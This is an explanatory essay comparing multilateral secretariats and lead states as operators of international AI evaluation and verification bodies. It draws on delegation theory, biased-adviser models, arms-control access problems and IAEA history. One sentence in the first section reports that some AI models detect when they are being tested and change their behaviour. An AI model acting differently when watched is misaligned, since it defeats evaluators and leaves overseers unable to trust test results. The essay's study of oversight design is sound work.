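# Who should run international AI evaluation and verification bodies: a multilateral secretariat or a lead state

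## What such a body does and the ways to run it

An international AI evaluation or verification body tests advanced AI systems, or checks that states and companies follow agreed rules about them, on behalf of several countries. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, collected forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models, from scientific panels to bodies that enforce restrictions.

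As of December 2026, no international body has the power to inspect AI developers around the world. The European Union comes nearest, within its own market. Since 2 August 2026 its executive, the European Commission, can compel developers to open general-purpose models for testing. The unit that would do the testing has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for AI risk (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

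Choosing who should run such a body is hard because very few countries have the skill to test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and access to those systems, while the risks reach every country. A state with the capacity to do the work, meaning the staff, money, computing power, access and secure facilities, may lack legitimacy, meaning the right to judge other states and their belief that it has that right, while a body that has legitimacy may be unable to do the work. The UN's scientific panel on AI located the inputs to advanced AI in "a handful of firms in a handful of countries" (quoted in McNeil 2026, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*). Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test frontier models by voluntary agreement with the large developers. Accascina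 (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, asks why the other 191 states should go without the assurance this testing provides.

### Evaluation and verification

Evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might test whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Verification means checking that a state or company is keeping a rule it has accepted, such as a requirement to run that test before releasing a model.

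An evaluation can be one part of a verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers may deploy powerful models widely only after someone has evaluated the risks to international security and found them manageable. Somebody must also establish that the company deployed the same model that was tested, and that it did not train another one elsewhere. The paper therefore divides the task into checking that large computing facilities are used as their owners declare, and checking that there are no undeclared uses.

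Verification needs kinds of access that evaluation can often do without. A developer who volunteers a model for testing has some reason to cooperate, even if it gains only a credential to cite, while a party that is breaking a rule has good reason not to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. A verifier who sees only what such a state chooses to show learns very little. Inspectors also need special tools. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, points out that without them, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing.

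Even parties that follow the rules have secrets to protect. A company does not want a rival to get its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a government does not want foreigners reading its military code. Arms control has dealt with this for decades through "managed access". *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes inspections in which the host may cover equipment with shrouds, switch off certain computers, or limit inspectors to designated areas of a site, perhaps chosen at random. If a party refuses inspection altogether, Baker and colleagues note, other states can treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

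Evaluation and verification are slightly less distinct than their definitions suggest. Some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). An evaluator may therefore face concealment by the model being tested even when the developer cooperates fully.

### The work, step by step

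Whoever does it, the work has six steps: setting the standard, obtaining access, measuring, judging, reporting, and acting on the report.

Setting the standard means turning a worry into something a tester can measure. "No model should make biological weapons easy to build" has to become a particular test, a threshold, and a list of the models it covers. Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying that a score falls below a threshold from knowing whether that threshold protects anyone, which their methods leave open. The science behind such tests is thin. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that benchmarks saturate (the best models all score near the top, so the test no longer distinguishes them), and that a certificate issued one day is a poor guide to a system that changes the next.

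In international law, access is based on consent. UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024) reprints sixteen principles that a UN commission developed in 1988. They include that the parties verify compliance themselves or through an organisation acting with their explicit consent, and that agreements should bind parties not to use deliberate concealment. A verification body cannot get access to a state that never joined the agreement. Within the European Union, the European Commission can compel access. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers access ranging from queries through an ordinary software interface, to source code, model weights and the machines that host the model, up to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, presumably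 so that the developer cannot learn the tests.

The next step is measurement. In an evaluation, the body runs the tests and records the results with their uncertainty. In verification, it compares what a party declared with what somebody can observe. For these observations, Baker and colleagues list security features inside AI chips, devices that tap network traffic or record power use, and human sources such as whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They consider the human sources the most readily available, and expect determined states to get round the technical ones until much more research is done on them.

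Judging whether a model has breached a threshold is separate from measuring it, and more political. Suppose a model scores 41 where the threshold is 40 and the margin of error is 3. Someone has to decide whether to call that a breach, and the decision has consequences for a company and perhaps for relations between two governments. UNIDIR's 2024 paper splits verification into monitoring, technical analysis and judgement, and says that the judgement is often political and may draw on much besides the monitoring data. The judge also can't wait for certainty. The older handbook's working standard for arms control is a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

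The body must decide how much to report and to whom. The full record of a test of whether an AI system can help make biological weapons could itself help someone seeking them, and it will contain trade secrets. Some treaties therefore limit inspection data to the relevant parties or to a designated body. The developer also has a claim to be heard. Under the EU regulation, it gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine.

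Last, someone has to act on what the body finds. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its global annual turnover, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* sets out, and in urgent cases it can keep a model off the European market while it investigates. It sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and can then test a model itself if the answers fall short. Few international bodies have comparable powers. Within the UN, only the Security Council can make binding, enforceable decisions, so a verification agency that finds a breach generally has to refer the matter to governments.

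One organisation need not take all six steps. The Council on Foreign Relations piece, which is about a US regulator, recommends separating safety specifications, infrastructure and evaluation from the start, in both structure and funding. The same could be done internationally, and most of the forms below divide the steps between a group of states and one of its members.

### From secretariat to lead state

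A multilateral secretariat is the permanent staff of an international body and answers to its member states collectively. According to UNIDIR's handbook, international civil servants do the technical work in the large arms-control agencies, an executive body of states oversees them, and a conference of all the parties sets broad policy. The best known of these agencies is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Members normally share the cost on the UN scale, which is based roughly on national income, and states with no capacity of their own can use the agency's techniques and data. A secretariat can also be small. The one for the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone is essentially a clearing-house for information, according to the handbook.

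Under a lead state, one government uses its own staff, money and facilities to do or direct the body's work. Other governments rely on its findings because they trust it or have no alternative. In arms control, the lead state's main asset would be its national technical means, the satellites, sensors and intelligence it already uses to watch other countries. According to the handbook, technically advanced states can be expected to keep these even where a multilateral agency exists, so a secretariat is rarely the only one checking.

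Several arrangements fall between these two. In a hosted secretariat, one state employs and pays a small staff that serves many states. It looks multilateral on paper because the members meet and adopt documents together, but the host controls the payroll, the building and the security clearances.

With a rotating chair or coordinator, states take turns directing the body, which may have hardly any permanent staff. Informal groups such as the G7 work roughly this way. This arrangement is cheap and quick to set up, and it can grow. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests working groups for the network of national AI institutes, and joint funding that could help the network establish a secretariat.

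In peer review, experts from some members assess another member, usually with a small secretariat to organise the visits. They often assess a government and its regulators, which avoids sending foreign inspectors into companies. Robert Trager, a co-director of the Oxford Martin initiative, proposes an AI standards organisation that would assess governments in this way, in a *Foreign Affairs* essay summarised in Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари* (2026). One of his precedents is the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering. It puts countries with weak controls on public lists, banks then pull back from them, and about 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards. The difficulty is that peer review relies on competent national regulators. High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer-security incidents and low-income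 countries have six, according to a World Bank count in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. That gap is at least a hint of how unevenly regulatory competence would be spread.

Two rivals can also check each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did this through data exchanges and on-site inspections under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Each side wants to see as much of the other as possible and has to accept the same scrutiny in return. The arrangement needs no third party, but it gives other countries no way to check for themselves.

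Finally, a national laboratory can work as a contractor for a shared board. The board, on which all members sit, decides what to test and owns the results, and the laboratory supplies the people and machines. European law has something similar on a regional scale. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to test models on its behalf, and the July regulation requires the Commission to consider the experts' ownership, staffing and contractual ties to developers. An international board would also have to consider the contractor's ties to its own government.

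### Five questions and one model

Two bodies with the same label, such as "multilateral", can work quite differently. Five questions describe a design better than its label does: who sets the rules, who does the testing, who pays, who sees the results, and who acts on them?

Suppose a company has just trained a new model. Its government and several dozen others have accepted a rule that no developer may release a frontier model widely until a test shows that the model gives novices no more than a fixed amount of help towards a biological weapon. The table sketches how a typical version of each form would work in this case, though real designs would vary.

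| | Multilateral secretariat | Lead state | Hosted secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules? | Member states, by vote or consensus | The lead state, perhaps after consulting others | Member states, working from the hosted staff's drafts |
| Who does the testing? | The body's own staff | The lead state's national AI institute | The host's employees, with help from other members' institutes |
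| Who pays? | All members, on an agreed scale | The lead state | Mostly the host |
| Who sees the results? | Staff and board in full; all members in summary | The lead state in full; others as it chooses | The hosted staff in full; members as the agreement provides |
| Who acts on them? | The board declares a breach; governments impose penalties | The lead state, through its own laws and export controls | Each member under its own laws |

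The differences matter most when the result is awkward, such as when the model scores just over the threshold and the company disputes the test. Under the secretariat, the finding goes to a board where the company's home government may well have a seat and allies. Any member can contest the decision, and it could take months. Under the hosted secretariat, the members chose the threshold together, but one government employs the people who ran the test. If the company is from the host country, the other members will want to know whether the staff can send them the full results without the host's permission.

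A lead state can decide in a day. However, when it evaluates a domestic company's model, the same government is promoter, tester and judge, and it may never get a foreign company's model to test.

An episode in June 2026 suggests what can happen when one government acts alone, although it involved export controls rather than an agreed international test. After reports that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts. The Commerce Department later cleared the more capable of the two for roughly a hundred American institutions. European officials had no seat on any board where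 they could ask to see the evidence, and Accascina writes that they complained publicly about depending on decisions made in Washington.

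## What theory says about delegation, bias and secrecy

The European officials who complained in June 2026 about depending on Washington had a problem that governments know well from trade, lending and arms control. For decades, political scientists studying those fields have asked when states hand a task to a common body, when they can believe a source that has its own interests, and how much inspection a state can safely accept. The classic work predates frontier AI, so applying it to AI takes some judgement.

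### Why states delegate, and how agents drift

A common body can do some jobs that separate governments do badly. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, identify centralisation and independence as the two properties that make such a body useful. If one organisation tested AI models for everybody, each government would not need to build its own laboratory and negotiate access with every developer. If it were also independent of any single member, governments that distrust each other could use the same results.

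Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal conjecture in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* that states will centralise more when they are unsure what others are doing, when they are unsure what their own actions will lead to, when many states have a stake, and when the temptation to cheat is strong. Frontier AI meets all four conditions fairly well. One of the paper's illustrations is the law merchant, who kept a central record of traders' conduct so that a trader could check whether a stranger had cheated before. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal add that other states can learn something about a government's goals from its willingness to let inspectors in, before the inspectors have found anything.

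"The Rational Design of International Institutions" treats control of a body as separate from how centralized its work is. One body can collect all the information while a few members decide how to use it. The paper's conjectures are that each state's control shrinks as the number of members grows, and that control becomes more unequal as contributions do. At the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, the larger economies supply more of the capital and hold more of the votes. An AI body that drew most of its testers, computing power and access from one or two countries would probably face a similar demand for more control from those countries. Giving each state one vote in the secretariat might be fair, but the body might then fail to get the members it most needs.

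Such bargains also outlast the balance of power behind them. Koremenos and her co-authors point out that Germany and Japan have never managed to reverse the 1944–45 decision that denied them permanent seats on the UN Security Council. A charter that gave one country a special role because it leads in AI today could be just as hard to amend after another country had taken the lead.

Once states have delegated a task, the body may not carry it out as they intended. *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, analyses this problem using principal-agent theory, which economists developed to study relationships such as that between an owner and a manager. The principal (here, the member states) conditionally grants authority to an agent (the organisation) and can take it back. The agent may then do things the principal does not want, which is called slack. It can shirk, by putting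 in too little effort, or slip, by shifting policy towards its own preferences. A testing body might shirk by re-running last year's tests on this year's models. It might slip by adding political bias to the list of dangers it tests for when its members had asked only about weapons.

States can limit slack by screening staff, monitoring the work and punishing failure, but these controls cost money and can be excessive. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion, the leeway members deliberately grant, from autonomy, the room for manoeuvre left after all the controls. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for particular results. An AI secretariat could also have little autonomy, even with an excellent charter.

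By definition, a principal can both grant authority and revoke it. Governments that merely rely on a lead state's tests can do neither, so they aren't principals. They can stop believing the results, but they can't replace the testers or change their instructions. A hosted secretariat is an awkward mixture, because the members agree the work programme together but only the host can dismiss the staff.

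### What a leading power can supply, and withdraw

The argument for a lead state starts from the fact that states are slow to agree. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made the classic case in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the 1930s slump was so deep and long because no country steadied the world economy by keeping its markets open and lending in a crisis. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was unwilling.

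Suppose, using invented numbers, that a testing programme costs 100 a year, and that the lead state gains 150 from it while fifty other countries gain 5 each. The lead state will pay the whole bill without waiting for the others, who benefit for free. If a new government in the lead state values the programme at only 90, it will stop paying, although the programme is still worth 340 to all the countries together. The other fifty gain 250 between them, so they could afford to replace it, but they would first have to agree on who pays, which they didn't need to do while the lead state was paying.

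Robert Keohane was more hopeful, arguing in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states can keep an arrangement going after the dominant power that built it has declined, because maintaining rules is easier than creating them and existing rules already supply useful information. His argument gives some support to starting under a lead state and sharing control later, but this would work only if other members had by then built up enough capacity to run the tests.

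A leading power can also influence an organisation that it does not formally run. Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011), which draws heavily on the IMF, describes two sets of rules. The formal rules give many members a voice in ordinary business. The informal rules let the leading state take over when its core interests are at stake, and other members accept this because the organisation would be worth much less to them if that state left. The leading state has reason to take over sparingly, since members will stop trusting the organisation if it does so too often. On this account, a multilateral secretariat for AI would probably work as designed most of the time, but act like a lead state's office in the few cases that mattered most to the leading power.

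The comparison with lending is imperfect because a test result is useful only to someone who believes it, whereas an emergency loan is useful to the borrower whatever the lender's motives.

### When a biased tester is worth believing

A biased adviser can be useful. In 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled how a rational decision maker uses imperfect advice, and showed that advice is very informative when an adviser known to favour an option recommends against it. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a danger that a neutral adviser would not have revealed.

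Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a body's verdict should change the estimated chance that a developer is violating a rule. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 developers are violating an agreed rule, so the prior chance of a violation is 20%. A neutral body catches 70% of violations and falsely accuses 5% of those who comply, so it makes 140 correct accusations and 40 false ones. An accusation therefore raises the chance of a violation to 140 out of 180, or 78%. The body clears the other 820 developers, of whom 60 are violators, so its clearance lowers the chance to 7%.

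A lead state testing a rival's developers might have better intelligence and be quicker to accuse them, but it might be slow to accuse its own companies when testing them. The table gives the results for all three.

| Who tests whom | Share of violations reported | Share of compliant developers accused | Chance of violation after an accusation | Chance of violation after a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
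| Neutral body, any developer | 70% | 5% | 78% | 7% |
| Lead state, a rival's developer | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| Lead state, its own developer | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |

Bias makes the lead state's accusations of rivals and clearances of friends weak evidence. A rival it accuses is still more likely than not to be innocent, and when it clears its own company, the chance of a violation falls only from 20% to 15%. Findings that go against its bias are more informative. Its clearance of a rival is stronger evidence of compliance than a clearance from the neutral body, and its accusation of a domestic company is the strongest evidence of a violation in the table.

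Which tester is better then depends on how the members will use the result. If they will impose penalties only when a violation is more likely than not, the lead state's accusations of rivals are never enough, even though it catches more violators than the neutral body does. But if the members want to lift export restrictions on a country once the chance of a violation is below 5%, only the lead state's clearance brings the chance that low.

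The choice of tester also affects whether developers comply. Under the neutral body, complying lowers a developer's risk of accusation by 65 percentage points, from 70% to 5%. Under the lead state, complying lowers the risk by 60 points for a rival's developer and by only 29 for the lead state's own. The neutral body therefore gives the lead state's developer much more reason to comply. It also gives the rival's developer slightly more reason, despite missing more of its violations, because it is less likely to accuse a developer that complies.

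Two testers can be more reliable than one. If a lead state accuses a rival's developer and a neutral body separately does the same, the chance of a violation rises to 91%. If the neutral body clears the developer instead, the chance is 19%, about what it was before either reported. These figures hold only if the two make their mistakes independently. A secretariat that relies on intelligence from the lead state will tend to repeat its errors, so their agreement will be weaker evidence than it appears.

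In Calvert's model, as in the table, the adviser's errors follow set probabilities. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) instead models a mediator who chooses whether to tell the truth. One side in a dispute must decide how much to concede without knowing whether its opponent is willing to fight, and the mediator has some information about this. If the mediator reports that the opponent is unlikely to fight, the first side will offer less, which makes war more likely. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always report that the opponent is ready to fight. The first side knows this and ignores the report.

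People believe a mediator that shares their interests to some extent. They trust it when it advises them to give way because it would have told them if they could safely hold out. But a mediator so partisan that it opposes concessions even its own side would want to make ("more royalist than the king," in Kydd's phrase) also has reason to lie.

Two cases illustrate this. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falklands. He was right, but they did not believe him because they thought he favoured Britain. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks while other Russians were warning that NATO was preparing to invade. Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, accepted NATO's terms, in Kydd's view because Russia was on his side. Other scholars dispute that reading of the Kosovo war. A study of crises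 between 1918 and 1988 provides some statistical support. It found that the state that started a crisis tended to do worse when the mediator was its own ally. But many of those mediators were great powers, which may have used threats and rewards as well as information.

The argument also applies to verification, with the message reversed. A secretariat whose main aim is to keep an agreement alive has reason to report that everyone is complying, because finding a violation could end the agreement, so members would discount its clearances. Japan, for example, might find an American clearance of a Chinese developer more reassuring than one from such a secretariat, because the United States would have been glad to report a violation. China would have no such reason to be reassured by an American clearance of an American developer.

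Kydd also explains that good mediators are rare because the ties that help a mediator understand one side can make the other side distrust them. Haig understood British intentions because he had long worked with British officials, but that history made him useless to Argentina. Similarly, a national AI institute that has worked closely with its country's developers knows their systems better than any outsider could, but those ties give foreign governments reason to doubt it.

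Bias does not help with every task. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) finds that a mediator biased towards one side is ineffective at building trust between two parties, and so is one that cares only about promoting cooperation. A credible mediator cares about the issue, holds a moderate position on it and can tolerate some conflict. Wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited bias. This is a point in favour of a permanent secretariat, which will have to deal with the same members next year, while the incentive is weaker for a government that may be out of office by then.

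*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) shows that consulting more advisers can leave a leader worse off. In its model, a leader can consult an adviser who shares the leader's aims but knows less, one who knows more but is more biased, or both. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to drop the like-minded adviser, because that keeps the better-informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader eventually drops the better-informed adviser instead. This tentatively suggests that adding a secretariat's opinion to a lead state's in an AI body could change what the lead state is willing to report.

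### Enough access to detect cheating, too little to expose secrets

The discussion so far has assumed that the tester has whatever access it needs, but most arms control proposals fail over access. Arming is expensive, and rivals would often be better off agreeing to limit it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they don't because inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating may also see things that help their side win a war. Fear of secret cheating can't be the whole reason, since a state could let inspectors look anywhere.

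An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep to the deal (the security requirement). If no level of monitoring meets both, no agreement is possible, even when both sides want one.

The floor comes from a comparison between what a cheat stands to gain and what it risks losing. Leaving out discounting of the future, a state will keep to the deal if

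[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which cheating would put at risk, G is the gain from having the new weapon, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side includes success as well as detection because, in the model, everyone learns of a new weapon once it exists.

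This example again uses invented figures, with S at 10, G at 25 and k at 1. If a secret programme has a 20% chance of succeeding in each period, monitors need to notice at least 25% of unfinished programmes. If the chance is 40%, they need to notice at least 83%. Faster progress makes cheating more tempting and steeply raises the minimum detection rate. If the most monitoring the parties can safely accept is 60%, a deal is possible only in the first case.

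Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three sets of negotiations, in arms races that account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and could be counted by spies from outside the shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and inspectors would have seen too much. Britain's Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

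Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that hid the weapons programmes and also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The case complicates the common rule, which Baker and colleagues apply to AI, that others can treat a refused inspection as evidence of a violation.

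The two scholars themselves chose the cases and judged how severe each trade-off was, so this is weaker evidence than a statistical test would be.

They did, however, find the same obstacle in very different periods and with very different weapons.

AI looks hard to limit by these standards. A large data centre, like a battleship, takes a long time to build and is visible to outsiders. But the computation inside is more like cyber weapons, Coe and Vaynman's example of something difficult to limit, because it leaves no large object to count and resembles civilian work. The same building may hold a company's trade secrets and a government's military projects. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states, which want to curb a costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

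Who runs the inspections affects both limits. A lead state with good satellites and intelligence can manage with less access. But whatever its inspectors see goes to a rival government, so the other side can safely grant less. A third party that reports only whether a state is complying would in principle remove the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman say that states may still refuse one because they fear that it is biased and will keep quiet about cheating, or that an adversary will infiltrate it. The CIA did infiltrate UN inspection teams in Iraq. A multilateral secretariat therefore solves the secrecy problem only if its members believe that it can keep secrets from the most capable intelligence services among them. Better measuring devices could also help by revealing less for each violation they detect.

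Partial access may be enough. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, no monitoring of the military bases where weapons work might take place. They argue that critics who wanted complete transparency were asking for a deal that Iran could not safely have signed. An AI agreement might similarly cover commercial data centres but not military ones, which would leave a known gap in monitoring.

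### The right to judge

A body could be accurate and discreet and still have no right to judge anybody. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) call having such a right normative legitimacy and being believed to have it sociological legitimacy. A lead state with good public relations could have sociological legitimacy without normative legitimacy.

In their account, governments may all agree that some institution is needed but disagree about which one, because each would do better under a different design. A shared standard of legitimacy lets them support the same institution for moral reasons without insisting on their favourite. The standard has to be less demanding than justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and because progress towards it needs working institutions.

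Buchanan and Keohane propose what they call the complex standard for judging whether a global institution is legitimate. Democratic states must continue to consent to it. It must be minimally acceptable in moral terms, which rules out serious violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative, and its conduct must roughly match its stated goals and procedures. Outsiders must be able to get the information they need to judge whether it meets these conditions, to hold it to account and to challenge its aims. Buchanan and Keohane argue that state consent alone does not make an institution legitimate, because many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, and it is unclear how their signatures could confer a right to rule. They also reject the demand that a global institution be as democratic as a state.

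*The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critical analysis of that standard, places it in a wider literature on a growing gap between how much power international institutions have and how well their right to govern is justified. Keohane later adapted the standards for settings with neither strong government nor a genuine democratic public, and international AI testing is also such a setting.

Neither a secretariat nor a lead state automatically meets the criteria of consent, benefit and integrity. A secretariat has a better claim to consent, but if it can't test frontier models competently, it adds little to what the national institutes already provide. A lead state may do well on benefit, at least until somebody else can do the work. It does badly on consent unless other democracies have agreed to its role and can withdraw that agreement. It also does badly on integrity if it applies a softer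 threshold at home than the one it announces for everyone.

Both would struggle to meet the demand for openness, because a verification body has to keep most of its data secret. The body could still publish its methods, its error rates on trial cases and its reasons for a judgement, and let outside experts with security clearances examine the rest. That would probably not satisfy a country with no cleared experts of its own.

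### What the models leave out

The neutral body in the worked example is idealised. Real secretariats depend on members for money and on developers for access, and their officials depend on governments for their next appointment. Officials who dislike being overruled may soften a report before it reaches a board that includes powerful states. If such a cautious secretariat reports only 50% of violations and falsely accuses 2% of compliant developers, its accusations become more convincing, with an 86% chance of being correct. But a developer it clears still has an 11% chance of being in violation, about halfway between the figures for a developer cleared by the neutral body and a company cleared by its own lead state.

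The example also assumes that everybody agrees on the error rates. Nobody has measured them for AI verification, so governments will estimate them from their opinions of the tester. An ally that thinks the lead state falsely accuses 10% of compliant rivals will take an accusation to mean a 69% chance of a violation. A government that thinks the rate is 30% will put the chance at 43%. The two can then reasonably disagree about whether to act on the same report. Trial tests on models with deliberately planted faults would narrow that disagreement more than another clause on impartiality.

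Most of this theory also focuses on states and leaves out companies, although the party with the most to hide in an AI test is often a private developer. The developer's home government may want to protect it, restrain it or buy from it. A government in a dispute with one of its own developers might be quick to accuse it, which would reverse the pattern in the table.

In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control between adversaries possible. States that had relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, and states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. A change of leader can also alter a lead state's bias from one election to the next, so members would have to reassess how far to trust its findings.

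## Case histories of multilateral inspectorates

Three international organisations run by multilateral secretariats have inspected or monitored states for long enough to have a track record. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects chemical plants and has overseen the destruction of chemical arsenals. A third body, also in Vienna, monitors the world for nuclear tests. Such inspectorates can miss a violation, be refused entry, or report a violation that no government acts on, and putting a lead state in charge would prevent only some of these failures.

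### The IAEA's board and staff

The IAEA dates from 1957. Its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, leaves most decisions to a 35-member Board of Governors. The outgoing Board picks the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, then the most advanced member in each region not represented among those ten. The full membership elects the other 22 by regional quota. Each governor has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority can find a state in breach, but the budget needs a two-thirds majority.

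The countries with the most expertise are therefore always on the Board, but the others can outvote them. An AI body could copy this by reserving seats for the countries with the leading developers. Koremenos and her co-authors expect large contributors to demand extra control, and reserved seats would partly meet that demand.

The Board appoints a Director General for four years, with the full membership's approval, and the Director General hires the staff. The Statute ranks competence and integrity first in hiring and wide geographical spread second. Officials may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets. The agency employs about 2,500 people and normally limits professional staff to seven years. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, by two former Australian officials, puts the number of inspectors at about 800, which probably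 includes the analysts and technicians who support them. They carry out almost 3,000 verification visits and checks in the field each year.

### From declaration to finding

A state that has signed a safeguards agreement tells the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and where, and sends the design of each facility. Inspectors check the design on site. On later visits they compare the operator's books with the material on site by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples for the agency's laboratory near Vienna. They leave seals and cameras so they can tell whether anyone moved anything between visits.

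At a plant that handles powders or liquids, the check is a stocktake:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A nuclear plant's material accounts rarely balance exactly, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA judges discrepancies against the amount from which somebody could make a bomb, which it sets at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Suppose a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a combined measurement error of 1%. The error is then 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such a plant can't rely on the annual books alone, so they also take stock more often and watch the material as it moves.

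If the figures don't add up, IAEA inspectors ask the state to explain. If they conclude it has broken its obligations, they report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to comply and reports the violation to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The IAEA can withdraw its own assistance and suspend a persistent violator's membership rights, but it cannot impose fines or sanctions.

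### Fifteen years to a model agreement

The IAEA Statute grants inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that an agreement covers. For its first decade, the agency mostly safeguarded individual reactors and shipments, some of which it took over from American inspectors. Its role widened only when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

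The Board then negotiated a model safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published in 1972, fifteen years after its founding. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan worried about cost and commercial secrets. The model therefore confined routine inspections to agreed points within declared facilities and let a state object to individual inspectors. It allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency hardly used them.

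Iraq had signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Inspectors visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and correctly reported that the declared fuel was in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA and a separate UN commission the right to look anywhere in Iraq. They found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspectors had no right to enter.

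The IAEA did better in North Korea soon afterwards. In 1992 its samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The United States then showed the Board satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites, and the agency asked for a special inspection, which North Korea refused. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, and the Council asked it to comply but imposed no sanctions. The secretariat had detected the false declaration through its own sampling, and a lead state's satellite photographs helped it decide where to inspect next.

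In 1997, forty years after the IAEA was founded, its Board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can choose to accept. States that accept it declare much more, including uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The protocol was the agency's first general tool for finding hidden programmes.

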